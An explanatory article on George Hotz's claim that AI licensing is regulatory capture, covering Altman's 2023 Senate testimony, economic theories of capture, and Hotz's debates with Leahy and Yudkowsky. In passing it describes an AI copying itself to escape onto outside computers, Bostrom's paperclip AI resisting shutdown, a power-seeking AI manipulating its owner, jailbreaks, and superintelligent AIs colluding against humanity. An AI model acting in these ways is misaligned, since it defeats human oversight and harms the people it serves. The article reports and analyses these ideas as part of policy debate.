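# George Hotz's claim that AI licensing is regulatory capture by the large labs

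## What Altman asked the Senate for in May 2023, and what regulatory capture means

In 2023 the American programmer George Hotz argued that restricting artificial intelligence (AI) in the name of safety would concentrate power in a few companies and governments and shut out everyone else. People often shorten his argument to the claim that AI licensing is regulatory capture by the large labs. Licensing here means requiring government permission to train or release certain AI models.

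Hotz first became known for unlocking Apple's iPhone in 2007, so that it worked on other phone networks, and later for breaking the security of Sony's PlayStation 3. He went on to found comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance system for cars, and the tiny corp, which develops open-source AI software and sells computers to run it. The large labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, in 2023 chiefly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The charge of regulatory capture against them rests largely on a request that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made to the US Senate in May 2023.

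### The request

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He began cautiously, saying the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing for models above a threshold of capabilities (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). His written testimony was looser still, proposing "licensing or registration requirements" (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). Registration is normally the lighter duty, since a company has to notify the government about a model but doesn't have to wait for approval.

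Altman gave firmer answers when senators questioned him. Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, adding that OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham then proposed an agency that could put a company out of business by taking away its licence. Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have that power.

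John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman's list is the fullest statement of what he wanted:

- a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can withdraw the licence;
- safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, which a model must pass before deployment;
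- audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

Altman said he had licensing in mind for models approaching artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and not for the models of the day. He was answering Mazie Hirono, who doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so vast a tool. When Jon Ossoff pressed him on where a law would draw the line, Altman said the easiest measure would be compute, the processing power used to train a model, though the threshold might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the line by capabilities, and offered two examples off the cuff: a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and a model that can help create novel biological agents. Under either measure, whether a company needed a licence would depend on its model,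 not its size.

### What he said about small developers

Altman himself brought up small developers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told Ossoff that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers working at a smaller scale. When Peter Welch later asked about the perils of an agency, Altman first said that America might slow down while China sped up. He then cited a regulatory burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

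Altman described to Welch a barrier to entry, which is a cost or rule that new competitors must overcome and established firms can bear more easily. He said under oath that such a barrier was something to avoid, although he is accused of seeking one.

OpenAI put the exemption in writing six days later. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would inspect and audit any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The three wrote that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models "below a significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation, and they called licences and audits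 "burdensome mechanisms".

The May post would exempt models below the threshold from licences and audits. At the hearing, however, Altman told Welch that small developers would still need to comply with some rules, because a smaller model can also cause great harm.

Both statements exempt weaker models rather than small developers, though in 2023 the effect was much the same. A start-up or volunteer project that built a model above the threshold would need a licence like anyone else. This would be a particular problem for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An agency can withdraw a licence from a company that runs its model on its own servers, but it can do very little about a model that thousands of people have already copied, so it has a reason to refuse open release in the first place. The exemption therefore protects small developers only while their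 models stay below the threshold, and Altman had said that the threshold might have to fall.

Altman's position also changed. By May 2025 he was among the executives urging senators to take a hands-off approach, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*. OpenAI has since written that federal rules should avoid "entrenching incumbents".

### What economists mean by capture

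Regulatory capture means that a regulator or a rule comes to serve the firms it governs rather than the public. The usual reference is "The Theory of Economic Regulation", a 1971 paper by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, quote Stigler's central thesis, that regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". They also note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper, though later writers attached it to him.

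Stigler treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. The state can do things that no company can do alone, such as forbid a rival to trade. Firms want that power used in their favor, and politicians want votes, campaign money and comfortable jobs after they leave office. Carrigan and Coglianese note that the benefits firms can get from this market include barriers to entry against potential competitors.

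Consumers are on the other side of the bargain and usually lose. ProMarket (2021) traces this point to the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why some groups organise better than others. A few producers with a lot at stake can agree on a lobbying campaign and pay for it, while millions of consumers with only a few dollars each at stake mostly do not notice. By this reasoning, AI in 2023 was a good candidate for capture because only a few companies were at the leading edge.

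For evidence, Stigler looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, and found them looser where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks competed less with the railroads. He also examined occupational licensing, in which members of a trade help decide who else may practise it.

A second retrospective in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in Stigler's paper. The first is overclaiming, and the main example is his most famous line. Stigler did allow that an industry may have regulation thrust upon it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder reading by Sam Peltzman, another economist in the same tradition. On Peltzman's account, a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. For example, American law requires a company to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, an expensive process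 that large firms manage far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but its compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

Peltzman's version is the more useful one for AI licensing. It does not require anyone to have plotted anything.

### Why a fixed cost favours a large firm

Suppose, using invented figures, a licence costs $5 million a year in tests, audits, lawyers and paperwork, whatever the size of the applicant. That is 10% of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue, and 0.1% for one with $5 billion.

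If both companies keep 8% of revenue as profit, the rule turns the small one's $4 million annual profit into a $1 million loss and cuts the large one's from $400 million to $395 million. If two such small companies close and the large one picks up their customers at the same margin, it gains $8 million in profit, which more than covers its $5 million fee. The large company would then be better off with the rule than without it, even though it pays the same fee as everyone else.

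Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs", after a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. A firm can gain ground by supporting a measure that hurts it but hurts its competitors more, even if its own product gets no cheaper or better.

The argument depends on how the fee is designed and how large it is relative to the cost of training. A fee in proportion to revenue would remove most of the small company's disadvantage, as would an exemption that the company qualified for. And where a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, a further $5 million is unlikely to keep a newcomer out. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman told Cory Booker that few companies would be able to train the most advanced models in any case, "just because of the resources required". He saw some benefit in this, because the government would have fewer companies to watch. A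 sceptic could fairly reply that this view suits Altman, whose company is one of the few.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle, also writing in 1983, described how a rule can have both sincere and self-interested supporters. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists made the public argument for the ban, and the two groups didn't need to deceive each other or even talk.

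At the May 2023 hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the large labs, wanted an agency as much as Altman did, though he had no leading model to protect. He also wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. When Welch asked about perils, Marcus brought up "regulatory capture" by name. He warned of a system that looks like action while nothing really happens, and that would "keep out the little players" because only big ones could carry the burden. He thought the agency should be designed to prevent this and did not treat the risk as a reason to drop it.

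The established companies disagreed about licensing. Christina Montgomery of IBM told Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed, and said only that some AI tools might "potentially" require a licence. IBM preferred rules on particular uses of AI. That position suited a firm that sold AI to other businesses and was not competing to build the largest model, so it does not prove that IBM was acting in the public interest. But it is evidence against the claim that the whole industry was asking for licensing.

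### Motive, effect and process

"Licensing is regulatory capture" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

One claim is about **motive**, that the labs asked for licensing to gain an advantage. OpenAI had a commercial interest in fewer competitors, but that doesn't show it asked for licensing for that reason, and the hearing does little to settle the matter. Altman told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman and had just accused the company of drifting from its mission, said that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was physically apparent. Neither statement rules out a business motive. Better evidence would be internal documents, or a record of lobbying for the provisions that hurt rivals and against those that bind OpenAI itself.

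The claim about **effect** is that licensing would shut out small and open developers, whatever anyone intended. Whether it would depends on details that Altman's proposal left open in 2023: the threshold for requiring a license, the cost of compliance, and how the agency would treat open-weight models.

The claim about **process** is that the agency would come to serve the labs once it existed. This was a prediction, since the agency did not exist in May 2023, and several senators thought it likely. Josh Hawley said that agencies usually get "captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that the companies would easily outmaneuver an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Kennedy's exchange with Altman was a small illustration of the problem. Kennedy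 asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself, and Altman said that he loved his current job and that OpenAI would be happy to recommend other people.

Proving one of these claims does not prove the others. The drug rules that Peltzman discusses put small firms at a disadvantage whether or not large firms schemed to bring that about, so the effect can exist without the motive. A lab might also seek an advantage and fail to get it because legislators set the threshold too high to affect smaller rivals. A captured agency might give every applicant a licence without checking anything, which would harm the public but would not keep start-ups out of the market.

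The three also leave open whether restriction is justified regardless of who gains from it. Licensing might be worthwhile despite reducing competition if a model could really help someone make a new pathogen, but it would be bad policy if the danger is imaginary, however good its supporters' motives.

### Others who made the charge

Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download, also objected to licensing in 2023. In May he compared a licence to train models with a licence to write code. He was chiefly concerned with the effects of licensing, which he thought would concentrate power further and slow progress.

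Bill Gurley, an investor at the venture capital firm Benchmark, said more about the companies' motives. In September 2023 he gave a conference talk on regulatory capture, with examples from telecommunications and medical records, then discussed the AI companies that were asking Washington for rules. In his view, established firms were seeking protection from competitors, and they had most reason to fear open-source AI. Both men had a commercial interest in the issue, since Hugging Face depends on open models and Benchmark makes its money from young companies. So does Hotz, whose company, tiny corp, sells hardware to people who want to run AI outside the large labs' data centres.

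## What Hotz said in his podcasts of June 2023

Hotz made his case in two long interviews in June 2023, about a month after Altman testified. One was with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, which released it on 20 June. The other was with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Both are mostly about chips, software and self-driving cars, with scattered remarks on politics. Nearly all of those remarks concern who should hold powerful AI, and Hotz says very little about how a regulator would treat the companies it governs.

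### The hearing and the tiny corp

Hotz had started tinygrad, free software for running neural networks, as a hobby. In Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, the hosts asked him why it had become a company. He answered that seeing Altman "go in front of Congress" made him realise he had to do it. He wondered how likely the government was to nationalise Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, or clamp down on access to compute. He wanted to make sure this could not happen "structurally".

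The dates complicate his story. The encyclopedia entry *George Hotz* puts the founding of the tiny corp at 5 November 2022, six months before the hearing. Hotz announced the company on 24 May 2023, eight days after the hearing, in *the tiny corp raised 5M* (2023), a blog post under his handle geohot. He had already received the money by then. So the hearing can't have given him the idea, though it may have persuaded him to commit to it. The post does not mention Altman, Congress or regulation. In it, Hotz expresses a broader worry that "large entities" will control most of the world's compute.

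Hotz gave yet another version of the story on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for George Hotz*). He said he had been thinking about AI chips and wondered how long Nvidia would stay out of government control if it became a monopoly. He said he liked Nvidia and wanted to keep power decentralised.

This is nearly the reverse of regulatory capture, because a government that nationalised Nvidia would be taking over a company. Hotz does not much care about the distinction. On Latent Space he referred to "large organizations in the government" and added that he was repeating himself.

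His remedy was the tinybox, a $15,000 computer that plugs into one wall outlet. Latent Space lists its speed as 738 teraflops, or 738 trillion arithmetic operations per second. Hotz puts the human brain at 20 petaflops, or 20,000 teraflops. Matching that would take about 27 tinyboxes and cost roughly $400,000, compared with the $1 million he quoted in the launch post for the same compute at existing prices.

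A tinybox could run the largest open-weight model Hotz knew of, Meta's LLaMA, which has 65 billion parameters. But he thought it could train a model with only about 7 billion parameters. He also doubted that owners could pool their machines to train a larger one, because data moves at 60 gigabytes a second inside a tinybox but at about 125 megabytes a second over a fast internet connection, which is nearly 500 times slower.

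Tinyboxes would let people run an AI of their own, but somebody with a large cluster would still have to train it and give it away, as Meta did in 2023. Hotz said he had lost $80,000 on Meta's shares the year before and thought the loss was worth it once the company released LLaMA. A rule that stopped Meta from releasing its weights would have undone much of his plan, however many computers he sold.

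### The steps of the argument

The discussion of AI safety starts about an hour and a half into the Fridman interview. Hotz did not number his points, but put in order, with what he told Latent Space, they come to this:

1. AI is dangerous because intelligence is dangerous. The threat comes from people who use the machine, and the idea of a machine rebelling on its own is "sci-fi B movie garbage".
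2. OpenAI has used safety to promote itself.
3. The people who end up with power are usually the wrong ones, so nobody should reserve AI for "trusted authorities".
4. Governments and large companies may restrict access to compute, which would leave AI with exactly such a group.
5. A single AI under central control is the dangerous case, and the danger goes away if everybody has one.
6. Good people outnumber bad people, so giving AI to everyone puts more of it in good hands.

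Only the second point is about motive. In 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and held back the full version for months, citing possible misuse. Hotz said the model was now laughable and that OpenAI had used safety "to hype up their company". Fridman suggested that OpenAI had been using a weak model to practise releasing a strong one. Hotz accepted this as "a charitable interpretation".

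Even if Hotz is right about GPT-2, wanting publicity for a product is different from wanting rules that keep rivals out. His complaint that OpenAI cited safety when it refused to say how large GPT-4 was doesn't show that it wanted such rules either. He gave his own figure, eight sets of 220 billion parameters, though Latent Space warned its readers that the GPT-4 discussion was mostly rumour. Companies have a commercial reason to keep such details from competitors, so at worst OpenAI gave a flattering explanation for a normal business decision.

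Hotz came closest to accusing Altman over the hearing itself when he compared him with Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He said on Latent Space that both Sams had gone before Congress and called for regulation of their own industries, and "only one of them is in jail". (Bankman-Fried was on bail that June, awaiting trial.) Hotz then called Altman a good guy with no interest in power for himself, evidently as a joke, since one of the hosts replied that they didn't have to go there. Hotz plainly suspected Altman's motives, but the comparison is not evidence of what they were.

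The fourth point is a claim about effect. Hotz worried about ordinary people losing access to compute, and he did not discuss audits, fees or the cost of compliance. He came closest to the economics of regulation in an aside about Twitter, where he had briefly worked. He said that engineers there were promoted for adding code, and that politicians similarly get ahead by adding laws.

The remaining points concern whether restriction is justified at all, and would hold even if Altman were completely sincere and licences were free. The third also gives some reason to expect a captured agency, because a regulator is one more small group with power. Hotz supported that point from his own experience, saying he had found about 95% of people in the hacking world good and about 95% of people in business bad. He conceded that this might just be his bias.

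### Paperclips and chickens

The fifth point refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, someone tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI isn't malicious, but it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people, and it resists being switched off because that would mean fewer paperclips.

Hotz told Fridman that safety advocates who want one model under their control are going to build what they fear, and that "there's no way you end up paper clipped if everybody has an AI". Many people who work on AI safety conclude instead that somebody must solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers or users intend, before anyone builds such a system.

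Hotz also used an analogy with chickens. A man dominates a shed full of them because he is smarter than they are, and Hotz said that if one organisation has all the intelligence, everyone else will be in the chickens' position.

Both versions depend on the many AIs being roughly equal. If one system pulled far ahead of the rest, its owner, or the system itself, would be the farmer again. Having many owners also helps less if their AIs are copies of the same few models and share the same faults. Hotz's plan risked this, since a tinybox owner would mostly be running whatever Meta had released.

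### What he conceded

Hotz thought the danger was real. When Fridman asked whether these systems could do a lot of damage, he said yes at once. On Latent Space he said there was a "decent chance" that AI kills 95% of people, although he expected humanity to survive.

He also said he would defend the argument that nobody should have such machines, just as he would respect someone who thought nobody should have guns. He would not respect the view that only trusted authorities should have them. In his view, this makes licensing worse than a universal ban, because licensing allows some people to do what others may not.

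Hotz told Fridman that it was fine for a company to keep its weights closed "because that's our product." He objected to secrecy in the name of safety, and he said he was more upset by OpenAI going before Congress than by its closed weights.

### Whether "regulatory capture" is his phrase

The phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in either interview or in the launch post, and neither interview covers licences for AI models. Hotz says there are thousands of hours of him on YouTube, so he may have used the phrase elsewhere.

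Others did talk that way, including Marcus and Gurley. Fortune (2023) reported that the audience at Gurley's talk shouted that regulation is "the friend of the incumbent". A later essay, *SB-1047, ChatGPT and AI’s Game of Thrones*, recalls that outsiders saw the hearing as just Altman's attempt at regulatory capture.

The common one-line version of Hotz's argument, that AI licensing is regulatory capture by the large labs, is best treated as other people's summary. It reflects his distrust of OpenAI's appearance before Congress, but it makes his case seem to depend on what the labs wanted, and most of it doesn't.

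### Whether it is enough that good people outnumber bad

Hotz told Fridman that anyone who believes in democracy believes that good people outnumber bad ones. He argued that giving AI to everyone is therefore sure to reach more good people than bad, whereas someone who gives it to only a few may pick bad ones.

The comparison leaves out that other voters can outvote a bad one, whereas it takes only one person to cause a harm such as the release of a pathogen.

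Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people have a powerful AI and ten of them want to cause a catastrophe. If each of the ten has a 10% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The other 999,990 users don't change this result unless they make the attacks less likely to work.

Hotz expected people to use AI for defence as well as attack. He imagined an intelligence agency sending a thousand bots to change his mind on Twitter, while an AI on his own computer recognised the campaign and filtered it out. He wanted an "AI firewall" for his mind and said he would pay a great deal for one. If such defences cut each attacker's chance of success from 10% to 1%, the chance that at least one of ten attackers succeeds falls to about 10%. With a hundred attackers, it rises to about 63%. His argument can therefore hold,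 but only if defences are very good and keep improving as the number of attackers grows.

It also works better against some harms than others. Hotz's examples were propaganda, advertising and spam, which people can block on their own screens and that do limited damage if some get through. He made an exception for nuclear weapons, partly because owning one is no defence against another. An engineered pathogen seems to fall in between. AI might help design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to make it and give it to everyone while the disease spread.

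Hotz also argued that bad people will get hold of restricted technology anyway, because they are the ones who get power. If a licensing scheme kept out eight of the ten attackers and the other two had a 10% chance each, the chance of a catastrophe would drop from 65% to 19%. If those two were the most capable, with a 30% chance each, it would drop only to 51%. Hotz would add that the people with permission may abuse their monopoly, a risk these figures leave out. He said he would "always take anarchy over tyranny". That choice is easier for him because he thinks wiping out the human species would be incredibly hard.

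Fridman thought a language model would make it easier for someone with money and bad intentions but no technical knowledge to do harm, for example by building a bomb. Hotz replied that someone who can't find bomb-making instructions without help won't be able to get the materials either, because they are "somewhat controlled".

That is a reasonable point, but it relies on a government restriction. Hotz accepts the state's authority over physical things and wants anarchy only for information. AI chips are physical, though, and he started a company partly to stop governments from limiting access to them.

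### What he has said and sold since

Hotz's position seems to have hardened by March 2026. According to summaries of his blog post *Closed Source AI = Neofeudalism* (2026), he attacks labs that warn AI is a danger to the public while seeking the exclusive right to sell it, and argues that customers who can reach AI only through a company's servers become something like serfs. According to another summary, *George Hotz Argues Closed-Source AI Creates a New Feudal Class System*, he describes the labs as increasingly intertwined with state interests.

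The post relates more directly to licensing than anything in the two podcasts, because in it Hotz rejects the compromise of limiting AI to a few vetted companies. He now regards the development of AI as inevitable, so in his view the only options are access for everyone or exclusive control, which nobody has justified. In 2023 he respected a third option, that nobody should have AI, and accepted keeping model weights closed as a business decision.

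Hotz also gave a new reason for treating AI differently from nuclear weapons. He said AI can produce further inventions, so whoever monopolised it would keep pulling further ahead. If he is right, this strengthens his case against concentration but also makes rough equality among many AIs harder to maintain.

Hotz has had money at stake throughout. He told Fridman that tinybox sales would jump whenever politicians tried to regulate AI or graphics chips, as gun sales do when they talk about gun control. He wrote in his launch post that the company would become very rich if it had even a small chance of breaking into Nvidia's 80% margins. Anyone who doubts Altman's case for licensing because OpenAI would benefit from fewer competitors has the same kind of reason to doubt Hotz's case against restriction, since he sells computers. Hotz could hardly object to this test, because he told Fridman,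 when discussing companies that might promise to keep comma.ai's software open, that he believes incentives rather than what anyone says.

His business has since moved closer to the kind he criticised. TBPN Digest's *Recursive self-improvement is the new AGI* (2026) reported in March that he was raising $20 million, at a valuation of $200 million, to buy an $11.5 million building in Oregon and order 3,000 AMD graphics cards. At roughly $2,500 a card, the building and cards would cost about $19 million. He planned to run AI models there and sell their output through OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. In 2023 Hotz had told Fridman that he disliked the cloud because of "who owns the off switch". He would own that switch in Oregon, although adding another small supplier does fit his earlier wish for 50 companies competing to sell compute.

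## The August 2023 debates with Connor Leahy and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In August 2023 Hotz defended his position against two people who wanted to restrict AI but did not run large labs. On 3 August he debated Connor Leahy on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Leahy had co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained and released open-weight models, and headed Conjecture, an AI safety start-up. On 15 August Hotz debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and had spent about twenty years warning about superintelligence.

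In their debate, Hotz and Leahy mostly argued about whether anyone could control a superintelligence and who should have one. They did not discuss licensing or the labs' reasons for wanting rules. Hotz did say that Google and OpenAI were not on the side of ordinary users, and he told "Sam", apparently Altman, who was not present, that he could not have half the world's compute.

### Leahy's objection to "everyone has an AI"

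Hotz began by saying that machine intelligence would keep growing unless something like a nuclear war stopped it, but that people could still influence who received it. He said he was not afraid to live among superintelligences, but he was afraid of a small group having one when he did not.

Leahy agreed with much of this. He thought a superintelligence controlled by a sadist could be worse than one that wiped out humanity by accident. But he did not expect anyone to be able to control one, because alignment was an unsolved technical problem. By default, he said, the superintelligences would fight or bargain among themselves and ignore people. He guessed that a group of capable researchers could solve alignment in about ten years, but feared that somebody would build superintelligence sooner. If Leahy is right, giving everyone a copy would not spread power, because people could not control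 their copies.

Hotz considered alignment a political problem. He said that an AI running his own software on his own computer would be on his side, while Google's AI would be on Google's side. Leahy asked whether Hotz, given funding and time, could build a model as good as Meta's LLaMA that nobody could jailbreak (trick into ignoring its instructions). Hotz said he could not. He said he could build an AI that wanted to help him, but could not make it immune to manipulation, especially by a more powerful intelligence.

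The distinction is fair, but it weakens Hotz's June plan for a personal AI that filters out propaganda. If a stronger AI can always manipulate a weaker one, a tinybox offers little protection against a company with thousands of times the hardware.

Leahy also asked why a power-seeking AI would not manipulate its owner. Hotz agreed that he couldn't stop it, and said he would be nice to the AI, "treat it as an equal, and hope for the best".

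### Two kinds of compute limit

Leahy wanted a temporary cap on the compute anyone could use to train a model. Hotz said he "kind of" agreed with a cap in principle, but that a limit anywhere near the compute used for GPT-3 or GPT-4 was far too low. He said he would start to worry when a computer could do a whole civilisation's worth of learning in a day.

Leahy wanted a low number mainly out of caution. If all of humanity might be at stake, he wanted a few years to understand how intelligence grows with scale. He also suspected that existing hardware might already be enough to build dangerous AI. People today have nearly the same genes as people 10,000 years ago but can build far deadlier weapons because they have learned better methods. Leahy thought current models were about the crudest way to build AI and, though he did not claim to know, that a training run the size of GPT-4's might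 produce something dangerous if someone found a better way.

Hotz replied that caution only makes sense if waiting is safe, and that a world full of nuclear weapons is not safe. He compared AI to his driver-assistance device, arguing that the device is an improvement if it causes one accident where there would have been five. Crash statistics can supply both numbers for cars, but nobody has equivalent figures for AI, so the comparison shows that a pause could lead to more deaths, not that it would.

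Hotz then proposed that no organisation should hold 51% of the world's compute, and said perhaps the cap should be 20%. "I would actually support that regulation," he said. When Leahy objected that the leading labs also had better software, Hotz suggested forcing them to make it open source. These proposals would give a government sweeping powers over private companies, and they show that Hotz would accept AI rules that fell on the largest firms and left small ones alone.

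Leahy's cap would have stopped the leading labs almost at once, whereas Hotz's would not have stopped any training run in 2023. In his blog post *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz (2023) put the compute of all the world's machines at 2 zettaflops, or 2 × 10^21 operations per second. At that figure, a company using 20% of the total for 100 days could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25, less than a hundredth of that. Hotz's cap would also rise as the world built more chips.

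Leahy thought that more than a hundred organisations already had enough compute to "break the world" if they found the right software. If so, preventing any of them from getting ahead of the others would do little good. But if serious harm takes a large share of the world's compute, Hotz's cap is the better one, because it targets the concentration that makes the harm possible and leaves everyone else free.

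### Open release, and whether restriction needs tyranny

Leahy asked Hotz to imagine that the two of them had found an algorithm that let a single tinybox train a superhuman AI. Hotz said he would post it on GitHub, where programmers share code. He argued that if he kept it secret, federal agents would take it and the worst people would have it to themselves.

He also doubted that any algorithm would bring a million-fold advantage and thought a tenfold advantage would not upset the balance of power. Leahy answered that such gains multiply. If one tinybox could match a great scientist, he said, its owner could run a thousand of them, and if those found another tenfold improvement, the owner would be 10,000 times ahead.

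When Leahy pressed him, Hotz accepted that openly released AI would also reach people who want to kill everyone. He compared AI to the encrypted messaging app Signal, which he considers a great good even though terrorists use it. Leahy liked Signal too, but for him the question was whether AI would favour attackers or defenders. He asked what Hotz would do if someone could use kitchen tools to build a weapon that destroyed the universe.

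Hotz said that in such a world everyone is dead whatever they do. Leahy thought people might still agree not to build the weapon and then enforce that agreement. Hotz believed this would take "some unbelievable degree of tyranny" and said "I'd rather die".

Hotz and Leahy disagreed most deeply about what makes people cooperate. Hotz thought modern societies are peaceful because governments have frightened everyone into obedience, and nobody can fight the FBI. Leahy described cooperation as a technology that people have improved over time. As an example, he cited a video of a politician screaming in a colleague's face in parliament without anyone throwing a punch, and thought that two centuries earlier there would have been gunfire. He said that someone who joins a pact against doomsday weapons gives up the freedom to build one but is far from living under a tyrant.

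Leahy asked whether a typical person is less afraid in the United States or in Somalia, where the government is weak. Hotz said the United States. He claimed to prefer the Somali kind of danger to a tyrannical government but admitted he was too weak to choose it and added that America gave him a better chance of building an AI.

Leahy made the stronger argument in that exchange, since ordinary law restricts people without enslaving them. But he did not explain who would enforce a worldwide compute limit or who would oversee the enforcers, and Hotz's fear was about that.

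### Yudkowsky's halt and the charge of capture

Yudkowsky was more specific about enforcement. About 16 minutes into the second debate, he confirmed that he wanted international control of AI chips and would take whatever level of restriction he could get. He and Hotz both called the prospect of a centre for such control terrifying, but Yudkowsky wanted it anyway because he thought the alternative was extinction.

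Yudkowsky had set out his proposal in TIME in March 2023. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved, and tracking of every graphics processor sold. Governments and militaries would get no exemption. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, its members should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He later added that he was not proposing the first use of nuclear weapons and did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

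A wish to protect the large labs seems unlikely to explain the call for a halt. The halt would have ended their most important work and left them no licence to hold. Yudkowsky also attacked the labs directly. He said that OpenAI's plan to have a future AI solve alignment should make any sensible person panic, and that Google's DeepMind had no plan at all. MIRI had no leading model to protect from competitors.

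Leahy's case is a little less clear, because Conjecture was a business and might have sold safety work to companies that new rules required to buy it. Still, a cap near GPT-4's level would have hurt OpenAI far more than it helped anyone selling safety work.

A lab could use Yudkowsky's warnings to argue for a milder rule that suits it, as Yandle's bootleggers profited from the Baptists' sermons. That would be a reason to examine the lab's rule closely, but it would not make Yudkowsky's argument wrong or mean that his own proposal was a scheme to protect OpenAI.

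The effect on small developers is harder to judge, since he named no figure for the ceiling. A tinybox running at full capacity for a year would perform about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4. A ceiling near GPT-4 would therefore have to fall about a thousandfold before it restricted a year-long training run on that machine. The halt would affect the owner sooner by requiring the machine's chips to be tracked and by preventing Meta from training larger models to give away.

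Hotz's fear of concentrated power applies fully to the halt. In June he had said he would respect the view that nobody should have powerful AI, and Yudkowsky's plan comes close to that, but somebody would still have to decide which clusters were illegal and when to bomb them. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in a note he wrote the day after the TIME article, saying that law is ultimately backed by force and that people who propose a law should be honest about its harms.

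Mark Miller, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, made a related objection in a later debate with Yudkowsky. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Miller shares Yudkowsky's long-term goals but thinks a treaty banning superintelligence would make a single dominant AI more likely, which he considers the greatest danger. For example, a secret project could break the ban while its potential rivals obeyed it. Yudkowsky's remedy would be tighter tracking and a credible threat of force, which would give the enforcers still more power.

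### Planets, moons and suns

Yudkowsky gave his most direct answer to "everyone has an AI" about 26 minutes into the debate. He compared human minds to planets and said that some AIs would be moons, which could help people, but others would be suns, which would work together. He argued that no number of planets and moons adds up to a sun.

The two had just discussed a match in which Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played against thousands of people who voted on each move. Hotz thought the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky replied that no group of humans, however well practised, could beat Stockfish 15, a modern chess program. Numbers can make up for a small gap in ability but not a very large one, so Hotz's majority of good people with ordinary AIs might lose to one far more capable system.

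Hotz asked why the suns would be on the same side. Humans fight wars against each other, and he expected AIs to do the same. He based this on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two AIs agree to seize humanity's resources and share them. If both keep the agreement, each gets 3 units. If one betrays the other, the traitor gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If both betray, each gets 1. Each AI gets more by betraying, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both betray.

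Researchers at MIRI had shown that certain simple programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's source code and prove how the other will act. Hotz was "99% sure" that complex systems in the real world could not. He argued that these systems would be enormous tables of numbers that nobody could prove much about, and that no sensible negotiator would hand over its source code. Yudkowsky thought that AIs with so much to gain from cooperation would be clever enough to find a way to achieve it.

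Commenters extended the argument in a LessWrong discussion, *george hotz vs eliezer yudkowsky ai safety debate*. One suggested that each AI could send a simple, readable program to negotiate for it, so that neither had to reveal itself. Another asked what would make the AIs obey the result. A third proposed ways to verify what code a machine is running. These comments give little support to Hotz's 99% figure.

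Hotz had also weakened his own argument twelve days earlier, when he told Leahy that people mostly team up to exploit somebody else, and gave the founding of America as an example. People form such alliances without reading each other's minds, and perhaps machines can too. People do it partly because they expect to deal with each other again. Hotz's calculation leaves out that expectation by assuming a single encounter.

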